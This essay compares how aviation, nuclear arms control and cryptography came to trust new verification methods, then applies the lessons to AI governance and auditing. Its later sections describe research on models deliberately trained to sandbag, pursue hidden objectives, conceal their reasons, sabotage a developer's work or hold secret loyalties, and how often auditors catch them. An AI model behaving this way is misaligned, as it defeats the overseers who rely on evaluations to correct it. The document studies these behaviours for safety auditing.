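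The new 737 did well in testing and passed 15,000 hours in April 1998 without a shutdown. On 9 May, while the FAA was still assessing it, an engine shut down in flight. Five more shutdowns followed by the end of July, from three root causes. The rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 engine-hours, well above the 0.05 limit for 120-minute approval. The FAA approved the aircraft about a year after it entered service, when it had flown more than 300,000 engine-hours and the rate had fallen to 0.020.

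The shutdown-free start was only weak evidence of reliability, because an engine with a shutdown rate exactly at the 0.05 limit has a 47% chance of running 15,000 hours without a shutdown. The FAA similarly concluded that serious failures in testing can show that a design is not ready, but that the absence of such failures does not show that it is ready.

This changed how the FAA explained its method. In 1994 it expected the tests to expose almost every cause of shutdown. By 2003 it said that the design and test requirements did not assure the same reliability as service experience. The requirements produced an aircraft good enough for the FAA and the manufacturers to manage safely while finding the remaining faults. Problem tracking was the "catch-all" for whatever the other elements missed.

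That approach depends on fixing faults faster than new ones appear. The 777 fleet grew slowly enough for this to work, but the 737 fleet grew so quickly that new problems arose before Boeing and the engine maker could correct the known ones. The FAA thought manufacturers of aircraft with high production rates might find it cheaper to wait for service experience.

### Three routes in the present rule

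In 2007 the FAA turned its guidance into a formal rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the manufacturer of a twin-engine aircraft can choose among three routes:

- **Service experience.** The world fleet accumulates at least 250,000 engine-hours, though the FAA may accept fewer if other evidence compensates. The shutdown rate must normally be no higher than 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 minutes, and 0.01 for longer distances.
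- **Early approval.** The manufacturer needs no service hours, but has to meet a revised version of the 777 conditions, including the engine teardown, the long demonstration flights and problem tracking.
- **A combination.** The fleet accumulates at least 15,000 engine-hours, and the manufacturer meets all the early-approval requirements except the long demonstration flights. A shorter flight test of diversions takes their place.

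The combined route uses 15,000 hours, the same number the new 737 had completed just before its engines began to shut down. That is far too few hours to prove reliability. The number makes more sense as a replacement for the demonstration flights, which would total fewer hours on fewer aircraft, and the other requirements still apply.

Even after the aircraft is approved, each airline needs its own approval to fly it on these routes, based on its maintenance, crew training and usually its experience. The FAA monitors shutdowns afterwards and can shorten the permitted distance or withdraw approval.

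When an airline exceeds a limit on engine shutdowns, the FAA investigates the cause before it penalises the airline, because one shutdown can distort the record of a small fleet. Ten twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown puts the fleet's rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the strictest limit, for the next 12 months. A fleet of 100 could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below that limit.

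### What AI governance can borrow

The most useful idea for AI governance is approval that requires failures to be reported and that a regulator can withdraw. A government could accept a new audit method for a limited purpose, require auditors to report every error they find, and stop relying on the method if the auditors cannot correct the causes. It could also approve the method and the auditing firm separately, as the FAA does with aircraft and airlines. But if dozens of companies adopted the method within a few months, errors might accumulate faster than anyone could fix them, as happened with the 737.

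AI auditors would find it much harder to copy the way the FAA designed its tests. The FAA had decades of engine failures to learn from, and could look up how many cycles usually passed before a problem appeared. Nobody has a comparable list of violations that AI audits missed. An auditor who planned 3,000 trials would have no basis for saying whether the trials would expose 99% of the weaknesses or 10%.

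Unlike an engine, a company under audit can also try to deceive its evaluators, and if one way of cheating is blocked, it can look for another. Boeing did not face this problem when it removed a known cause of engine shutdowns. The aviation approach therefore suits failures that nobody causes on purpose, such as a power meter overheating or an evaluator's software losing data. Testing for deliberate evasion requires people who try to evade detection.

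The FAA could also make some mistakes without causing a crash. When an engine shut down, the crew noticed and could normally reach an airport on another engine. Engineers could then find the cause and fix the rest of the fleet. A missed AI violation may leave no visible sign, and there may be no second safeguard. Governments could recreate part of this safety margin by first using a new mechanism alongside an independent check, in cases where a missed violation would not be catastrophic.

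Most passengers never saw the evidence that the Boeing 777 was safe. When Airbus, Boeing's rival, asked for public review of the risk models behind ETOPS, the FAA replied that such analyses normally stay confidential because they contain proprietary information. The public had to trust the FAA's judgement, which is not always sound, as the later crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Companies under a domestic AI law might accept a similar arrangement, in which a government agency sees their secrets and vouches for the result. Rival states have no such agency above them, so each would need evidence it could check itself.

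## How arms control came to rely on new verification methods

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union trusted the other to keep its word, yet between 1972 and 1991 they went from watching each other by satellite to letting foreign officers count missiles on their bases. Arms controllers call such checks verification, and most of the methods had no operating record when states first agreed to them. States dealt with this partly by starting with weak checks and partly by trying out stronger ones before relying on them.

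### Weak checks before strong ones

To verify the 1972 missile treaties, each side relied on satellites and other means it already controlled. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections because it feared espionage, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Each side could use satellites without the other's permission, but satellites could not show what was inside a building.

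The United States and the Soviet Union first accepted inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. They did not accept inspections of their long-range missiles, which mattered more to them, until the START treaty of 1991. The inspectors used simple methods, mostly counting missiles and measuring their length, and each treaty capped the number of inspections a year.

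The INF Treaty let both militaries find out how much foreign inspectors would learn and disrupt, at sites for weapons they were giving up anyway. Experience also showed them which checks they could drop. Earlier treaties had stationed permanent monitors outside a few missile factories, and the New START treaty of 2010 ended this practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. New START kept an exchange of flight-test data that the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, thought unnecessary. Some senators insisted on it because it had been central to the treaty's predecessor, so a long record can also keep a check in use after it is no longer needed.

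The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, developed similarly. It began with research reactors and during the 1960s extended its inspections to all of a state's declared nuclear facilities. Short-notice inspections are now routine, but according to an IAEA history that Baker quotes, governments would at first have considered them "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty".

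Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. Some weak systems stay weak for decades, though, so this doesn't show that weak systems usually become strong.

### Two explosions to compare two methods

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Thirteen years later neither had ratified it, because they could not agree on how to measure the yield of an explosion.

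The Americans wanted to use a system called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a shaft near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed of the crushing indicates the size of the explosion. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the cable had to be within 10 or 15 yards of the blast, whereas the Soviet method measured tremors from many miles away. Both methods had drawbacks, because distant tremors depend on the local rock as well as on the bomb, and a foreign team working a few yards from a weapon might learn its secrets.

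Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. Their solution was to explode one bomb at each country's test site and have both sides measure both explosions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*). By the time the governments signed the agreement, the Soviets had dropped their objection about spying, so the remaining question was whether CORRTEX was accurate (Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*).

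The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988. It cost $25 million and its only purpose was to demonstrate the measuring equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. An American participant said that his side had never before seen Soviet figures for the size of a test, or Soviet geological data. The second explosion took place on 14 September at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The United States was promoting CORRTEX, and the White House declared that same day that the experiments had demonstrated the method's effectiveness (Reagan Library, 1988).

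Two explosions could reveal a large error but not how often a method would go wrong. They were persuasive mainly because each side had its own instruments at both sites and could compare its readings with the other team's, so neither had to take the other's word. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that the comparison made it possible to agree on verification rules and that the treaty was in force in 1990.

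### How rivals can share one device

Sometimes both sides have to rely on the same instrument. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads.

A detailed reading of a warhead would satisfy an inspector but might also reveal the warhead's design. Engineers therefore proposed an information barrier, which keeps the reading inside the machine and shows only a red or green light. Green might mean, for example, that the object contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium. But MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues point out in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* that the barrier also hides the evidence the inspector needs. A dishonest host could supply a machine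 that always shows green.

Testing the machine on known samples would not be enough to show that its readings can be trusted. Geelhood (2001) warned that a hidden feature could change the reading in response to a secret signal, and a test would miss it unless the host sent the signal. Somebody therefore has to open the machine, but the host won't let inspectors open one that has measured a warhead. Both sides will also want to be the last to examine a machine before it is used.

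MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a procedure to satisfy both:

1. The two sides design the device together and allow no parts that either side cannot understand.
2. The host checks several identical copies to make sure that they leak nothing.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for use and at least one more to take home.
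4. The inspector's engineers examine the copy they took home and compare it with the agreed design.
5. Both sides test the copy chosen for use.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

The host does not know which copies the inspector will take away, so altering any of them is a gamble. Suppose there are *N* devices, the host has altered *m* of them, and the inspector opens *k* at random. The chance of finding at least one altered device is:

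1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and the fraction is the chance that every opened device is unaltered. With 20 devices, 2 altered and 5 opened, there are 15,504 possible selections, of which 8,568 contain no altered device. The inspector therefore has about a 45% chance of catching the host. To raise that chance to 90%, the inspector would have to open 14 of the 20.

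A 45% chance of catching the host is better than it sounds if the inspector uses only one of the 15 remaining devices, because the host's plan also requires that device to be an altered one. The host avoids detection and has an altered device used only about 7% of the time. Altering more devices hardly helps, since even the host's best choice, altering three, gives it an 8% chance of success and a 60% chance of getting caught.

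The inspector's odds are worse if all 15 remaining devices go into service and one altered device is enough to cheat. The host would then alter just one, and opening five devices would reveal it only 25% of the time. The formula also assumes that engineers always recognise an altered device when they open it. If they recognise it only half the time, the 45% chance of detection falls to 24%.

Random selection has practical difficulties too. The inspector has to be sure that nobody swaps or changes either copy after selection, which is hard when one of them is in a foreign weapons facility. A final test would ideally use plutonium samples that the host could not recognise, but MacArthur, Hauck and Thron could not see how to arrange this inside the host's building. They admitted that the practicalities of random selection were "not well understood".

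Britain and Norway have tried parts of this approach. They began developing an information barrier together in 2007, and in December 2008 they practised a visit to mock weapons facilities in Norway, with Britain playing a country without nuclear weapons (UK government, 2010). Such rehearsals can show whether the rules are workable, but friendly governments are unlikely to test each other the way hostile ones would.

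### A network that started before its treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine that have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

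The countries that signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty built its monitoring network even though the treaty has not entered into force. By the end of 2025, the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect, the CTBTO, had installed and certified 293 of 321 planned stations, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. The CTBTO shares the raw data with its members, so a government that distrusts the CTBTO's analysts can have its own analysts examine the data.

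Six of the fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996 were North Korean, and Baker reports that the network detected all six. Because North Korea announced the tests, the detections could be checked against known real events, which is possible for few detectors. By the zero-failure bound, however, six detections out of six show with 95% confidence only that the network misses fewer than 39% of such tests. All six tests also took place at the same site.

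There is more reason to trust the network than that figure suggests, because earthquakes test its seismic stations every day. Countries and research institutes also have their own seismometers, which would help expose a large error by the CTBTO.

Running the network early has also kept rivals cooperating when political relations worsened. Russia completed its share, 32 of the 337 stations and laboratories, in December 2023, shortly after it withdrew its ratification. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, described this in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview with Chernenko for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. He also said that the network was designed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT and can now detect explosions of 500 tonnes. He does not expect the sensors ever to detect every smaller explosion.

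In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denies. An American official put the alleged test's seismic magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The CTBTO's monitoring network recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were far below the size at which it can identify a nuclear explosion (CTBTO (2026)). Its data therefore neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

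### Rehearsing an inspection

The treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve such disputes. At least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve an inspection, and none can take place until the treaty is in force. The CTBTO has therefore rehearsed inspections for almost two decades without being allowed to conduct one.

The CTBTO held its first full exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008 and its second in Jordan in 2014. In Jordan, inspectors spent five weeks searching nearly 1,000 square kilometres with 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty permits. *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (Global Issues, 2014) quotes Lassina Zerbo, who then led the CTBTO, as concluding that it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us". Floyd's account of the gap below 500 tonnes is more careful than Zerbo's claim.

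A smaller exercise in Hungary in 2024 had 40 stand-in inspectors and a search area of 382 square kilometres (Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024)). The third full exercise took place in Namibia in October and November 2026, with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia. Floyd told Chernenko that an international group had written the scenario and placed physical evidence in the landscape without using nuclear material. One team searched for the evidence, while others played the inspected state and the states that had requested the inspection.

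Even if the inspectors had reached the right answer in all three full exercises, that would show with 95% confidence only that they fail less than 63% of the time. The exercises are more useful for revealing the problems that arise when people with tonnes of equipment have to work together in a desert. Floyd says nobody can foresee these problems by planning on paper.

Field exercises are also easier than real inspections in some respects. A paper for the CTBTO's 2025 science conference, *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise*, notes that the organisers can choose the location and prepare in advance, and describes some artificiality as unavoidable. A government that had really tested a bomb would have chosen the place itself, and would have much more reason to obstruct the inspectors than the people who played its part in the Namibia exercise.

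### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The worst known failure of nuclear verification happened in a system that was working as designed. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, each state declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors then count containers, take samples and compare the results with the state's accounts. They use the arithmetic of random sampling to decide how many containers to measure, so that they have at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. The IAEA could therefore state a detection rate without waiting for anyone to cheat.

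That rate applied only to places the state had declared. Iraq came close to making a nuclear weapon in secret facilities, some of them next to buildings the inspectors visited. The outside world discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA's system also failed to detect secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria.

The negotiators left this gap because they assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret facilities and report them, and that few states could produce weapons material on their own. They also thought that governments would refuse to let inspectors move around freely. The assumption about intelligence agencies proved wrong in Iraq, and producing weapons material became technically easier over time.

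The IAEA made reforms quickly where it already had the authority. It began to require design information earlier and to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work. For broader powers it needed a new agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities and, with some exceptions, let inspectors visit other places when suspicions arise. But each state must accept the protocol separately, and many still have not.

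The IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret facilities and still depends heavily on tips from intelligence agencies. For 2021, it reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities. The protocol's stronger rules gave inspectors better ways to investigate suspicions, but did not establish a detection rate like the one for declared sites.

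### How good the record is

Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, compared the strongest widely used verification system in each kind of treaty with the weaker systems that came before it.

| Kind of treaty | Strongest system | Known serious challenges to it | Record of earlier systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the spread of nuclear weapons | IAEA inspections with the Additional Protocol | Undeclared work in Iran, which the IAEA detected | Missed secret facilities in at least four countries |
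| US-Russian missile limits | Inspections combined with satellites | A banned Russian missile, according to the United States | Several accusations, with ambiguous evidence |
| Nuclear test bans | The global sensor network | Six North Korean tests, all detected | A possible secret test in 1979, still in dispute |

Baker concludes that the strongest systems have had no known major failures. This is encouraging, but it rests on very few attempts to cheat, and the Additional Protocol in particular is nearly untested against secret weapons programmes. The missile case is also unclear. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty 26 years after it entered into force, and Baker concludes only tentatively that the treaty's monitoring was adequate. If it was, that would be mostly due to satellites and other national intelligence, since the inspectors visited only declared sites.

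The table includes only known violations, so it would miss any that were perfectly hidden. Baker argues that there are probably few of these. States usually want others to know about their nuclear weapons, since a secret weapon deters nobody, and new governments sometimes reveal what old ones hid. An AI developer might have less reason to reveal a forbidden model, because it could profit from using the model in secret.

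Good verification doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last. The United States left the INF Treaty over a disputed Russian missile, and New START expired in February 2026.

### Whether AI has anything to measure

Arms control measured potential harm only indirectly. START inspectors counted missiles and left others to judge whether a government might fire them. An AI agreement could similarly limit something inspectors can count, such as the chips in a data centre or the computing power that goes into a model. This would address the main objection to the comparison, which is that nobody can measure an AI system's potential for harm the way inspectors measure neutrons.

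Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are physical objects that states can find and monitor. They say rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today, but could be after a few years of serious work. They also point out that engineers began developing verification equipment for the INF Treaty years before it was signed.

This answers only part of the objection. A missile does about the same damage from one year to the next, but better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same chips. A limit on computing power would therefore protect less and less unless the parties kept revising it. The objection also still applies to agreements about what a model may do, rather than how much computing it uses.

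Random selection is also harder to use with chips, because it works only if inspectors can open a device and treat it as representative of the others. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to check one fully without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. In some schemes, a single altered chip could give a thief access to a whole group, and opening a few devices helps least in that case. The researchers suggest surrounding the chips with simpler hardware that both sides can inspect.

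The method would work much better against cheating that requires many altered devices. If a state had to tamper with 1,000 of 10,000 power meters to hide a training run, inspectors who opened 29 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that had been altered, provided they could recognise the tampering.

Time may be the greater difficulty. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to enter into force, and the sensor network is still incomplete after 30 years. AI changes much faster, and private companies do most of the work on it. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete verification system whose powers can expand without a new treaty. In the IAEA, changes that a majority vote could approve spread years faster than those each country had to ratify. But governments may rely on an incomplete system as though it were complete, as they did before 1991.

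Two rival states could copy the Joint Verification Experiment without agreeing to any limits on AI. Each would carry out a training run of known size in one of its own data centres, the other would measure it, and they would compare results. This would show whether the instruments were accurate and whether they revealed too much, but not how well they resist cheating, because neither side would be trying to hide anything.

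## Trials with planted faults and public attack

In a planted-fault test, one group hides known violations, another uses the mechanism to look for them, and a referee counts how many the second group finds. Testers can then calculate a detection rate without waiting years for somebody to cheat.

A test with planted faults can discredit a long and apparently good record. American federal screeners had been checking airport passengers for more than a decade when undercover investigators got mock weapons and explosives past them in 67 of 70 attempts, as ABC News reported in 2015. The screeners' routine work could hardly have revealed this failure rate.

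In AI, researchers have mostly planted faults in models. A regulator could also hand a certifier a file containing known false statements or tamper with some power meters before an inspection.

### Designing the test

Researchers plant a fault in an AI model by training a copy of it until it reliably does something wrong, such as favouring one country's interests in political discussions. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

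One of the strictest designs so far comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with two partners. Sandbagging means that a model deliberately scores below its real ability. A red team prepared five models, of which two were sandbaggers and three were harmless. A blue team, which did not know how the red team had trained them, had to say which were which. A referee enforced these rules:

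- Each sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher when given a password, which proved that it really was holding back.
- The harmless models could have odd habits that might confuse the blue team, but could not lose more than five points on any test.
- To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident about each sandbagger and no more than 50% suspicious of each harmless model, and its evidence had to be clear enough for the referee to follow.

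After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three harmless models. In a second phase, when it could also retrain the models, it classified two correctly, which is still below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

The harmless models are essential to this design. Without them, the first result would have been reported as "one of two found", and a team could have scored perfectly by flagging every model. False alarms matter even more when real faults are rare. Suppose a method catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and a regulator applies it to 1,000 models, of which 50 are faulty. It will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged models will be sound.

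Auditors should not know which faults to look for. Ideally, they should not know that they are being tested either, because people who expect a planted fault look harder. Some airport scanners solve this by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The people who build an auditing tool should also not practise on the models that will later be used to test it, but researchers often break this rule because good test models are scarce.

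### What a score supports

If an auditor finds all *n* planted faults, the zero-failure bound puts the detection rate above (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*) at confidence *C*. For 20 out of 20 at 95% confidence, the bound is 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%. A single miss lowers it noticeably, especially in a small test.

| Faults planted | Detection rate is above, if all found | Detection rate is above, if one missed |
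|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 50 | 94% | 91% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% |

Three out of four is an observed detection rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 99%. An auditor whose true rate was at the bottom of that range would score three or more out of four in about one in 40 such tests, and one at the top would score three or fewer about as often.

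Planting 20 faults is still far quicker than waiting for ordinary audits to encounter 20 real violations.

The formula assumes that the planted faults are a fair sample of the real ones and that each is a separate trial, so 20 copies of one fault do not count as 20 faults. Most AI results are weaker than they look for this reason.

### One hidden objective and four teams

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in March 2025. Developers often train a model with an automatic grader, called a reward model, that scores its answers. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a version of the company's Claude model on invented documents about 52 biases that such graders supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit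 some of these biases and to conceal why it did so. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the grader and not just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three of them could examine its internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, did not.

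This is the result given as "three out of four" in the earlier example, and even the range of 19% to 99% overstates how much it shows. All four teams were looking for the same objective, so the experiment contains only one planted fault. At best, the range estimates how often a team would find that particular fault, and even that estimate is weak because the teams were not interchangeable.

On its own, the result only suggests that auditors need deep access, though it is often taken as evidence that they do. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the one team to fail would be the team with the least access. Later work makes luck a less likely explanation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a rerun in which automated auditors investigated the same kind of model without its training data. With the older tools for examining the model's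 internals, they succeeded less than 3% of the time. Those tools had mainly helped auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the documents that caused it.

That is a problem for real audits because a model that develops a bad objective by accident may have no revealing documents in its training data, or so few that nobody finds them.

### Automated auditors

Human teams can't repeat the same game because they know the answer after the first time, and there are too few expert auditors for a large sample. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) therefore used AI agents instead. A single agent found the objective from the Marks experiment 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it 42% of the time. Anthropic admits that it had also used the model being audited to develop the agents. A different agent uncovered seven of ten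 other planted behaviours, though a person had to review its transcripts. With only ten cases, that result is consistent with a true success rate of about 35% to 93%.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They trained 14 behaviours, from flattery to a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, into models in four ways each, making 56 models. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

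There were large differences behind the average. The chat-only agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Success also varied with the training method. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. A regulator can't take a single detection rate for "AI audits" from these results, because nobody knows which of these cases the next real fault will resemble.

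*AuditBench* also favours the auditor. The agent could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, so nine wrong accusations carried no penalty. All 56 models had a planted fault. The agent made 16 attempts on each model, or 896 for each tool, but these covered only 14 behaviours.

Scores have risen since. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. An agent with this tool identified 59% of the *AuditBench* behaviours, against 53% for the next best method they compared. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an agent scored 83% to 91% with a method that adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and 42% to 44% without the method. That result covers only the half of the models that learned their behaviour from written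 descriptions, which Sheshadri and colleagues had found easier to audit.

The older experiment is still difficult. With the add-on, a rebuilt copy of the Marks model admitted to 16 of its 52 habits, compared with two without it. It never mentioned the objective behind them.

The most encouraging result comes from *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), which tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. One researcher, without knowing which were which, used an automated agent's results to classify all five correctly within two hours.

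The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two but left them out when it summarised about 2,100 transcripts. The human found them by reading the most suspicious transcripts. A company can fix this sort of weakness once a test exposes it.

Three detections in three trials support only a detection rate above 37%. More importantly, Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide. In the sandbagging game, where a red team had designed models to fool the blue team, the blue team did worse than chance. Two small games can't settle how much of this difference is due to concealment, but a relying party should not use the auditor's success to predict how well it would detect models designed to hide.

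### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The extra training that plants a fault can also leave traces that a natural fault would lack. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. The tools for reading the models' internals still worked far better on some versions than on others. They often worked worse when the researchers mixed the quirk into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise.

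This suggests that the usual tests are too easy, but an unrealistic fault can also make a test too hard. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour often damages the rest of the model, badly enough that it repeats itself in ordinary conversation. One common tool for reading a model's internals worked better on models that had kept their general abilities, so a poor score may reflect a badly made test model. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that each test model still converses, reasons and answers factual questions like the original.

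A model trained to have a fault sometimes barely shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 *AuditBench* models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Six of the 13 failed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of those six may not have missed much.

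Auditors can often get a planted secret out of a model by asking in the right way. *Pando* (2026) points out that a good score may then be weak evidence that the tools for examining the model's internals helped.

Planted-fault tests are still useful for comparing methods on the same models and for showing that a method doesn't work. If an auditor can't find a fault that is definitely present, there is little reason to trust them with subtler ones. But nobody yet knows how well success on planted faults predicts success on faults that arise naturally, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges about its own field. The best available check would be to keep a list of faults that developers discover in real models by other means, and see whether the audit methods would have found them.

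### Letting strangers attack

Testers can only plant faults they have thought of, so a mechanism can detect every planted fault and still have a weakness they missed. Cryptographers deal with this by publishing a new cipher in full and inviting anyone to break it.

In 1997 NIST asked for a successor to DES, its ageing encryption standard, and the following year it accepted 15 designs. The contestants were expert codebreakers with good reason to attack each other's work, and they quickly broke several designs. Rivals worked out an attack on Deutsche Telekom's cipher, Magenta, at the same conference where the company's team presented it. NIST reduced the field to five in 1999, and in 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, which now protects much of the world's data.

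Nobody had broken any of the five finalists, but NIST could still use the attacks to compare them. A cipher scrambles data in repeated rounds, so analysts can attack weakened versions with fewer rounds. The best attacks on the main version of Rijndael reached six or seven of its ten rounds. NIST judged this margin adequate, though it thought some rivals had a larger one, and it valued Rijndael's speed. In the first ten years after Rijndael became AES, the best published attack on the full cipher in normal use was only about four times faster than trying every key, too small a gain to matter in practice.

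SIKE, by contrast, failed under public attack. It was a candidate in a later NIST competition, for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and was based on a scheme that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011. In July 2022 NIST kept it in the competition for another round of study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that recovered the secret key of SIKE's smallest standard version in about an hour on a single processor core. Companies that had tried SIKE on real traffic had run it together with an older cipher, so breaking SIKE alone did not expose their users.

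Eleven years without a break had been some evidence of the scheme's security, but not much. By the formula for an observer who starts with no opinion, a system that has survived 11 years has a 92% chance of surviving one more and a 50% chance of surviving another 11. The competition led more experts to examine the scheme, but apparently not experts in the right field. The attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew. There had also been a warning in 2017, when Christophe Petit broke some unusual variants of the scheme by exploiting extra information that it made public. The 2022 attack exploited the same information. Partial attacks deserve close attention, as did the odd wear that engineers neglected in the Boeing 777's test engines.

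Surviving public attack therefore means little unless we know who attacked, for how long and for what reward. Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of SIKE, and the Leuven attack broke it in minutes. Money helps, but it attracts only people willing to report what they find. A government that broke a cipher might prefer to keep quiet and read its rivals' messages. IBM's designers of DES knew by 1974 of a powerful attack method that academic researchers published only around 1990.

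Public attack is better than a planted-fault test at revealing kinds of weakness that nobody expected, but it does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many weaknesses there were to find. A mechanism that has to withstand a determined opponent therefore needs both kinds of test.

Some AI mechanisms suit public attack better than others. The designers of a power meter could publish its plans and hand out samples, much as cryptographers publish a cipher and keep only the key secret. Auditors can publish their general methods but have to keep their exact tests secret. They could still run a competition in which outsiders build faulty models and submit them to the auditors. The organisers would have to report how many capable people took part, since a challenge can go unbeaten simply because nobody seriously attempted it.

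### Showing that a hidden property is absent

Laws increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu object that a model hiding an objective can behave in tests just like a model without one. Their objection applies however well the testers work. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept behavioural tests as evidence for more limited claims, such as that a model's bias stays within a set limit.

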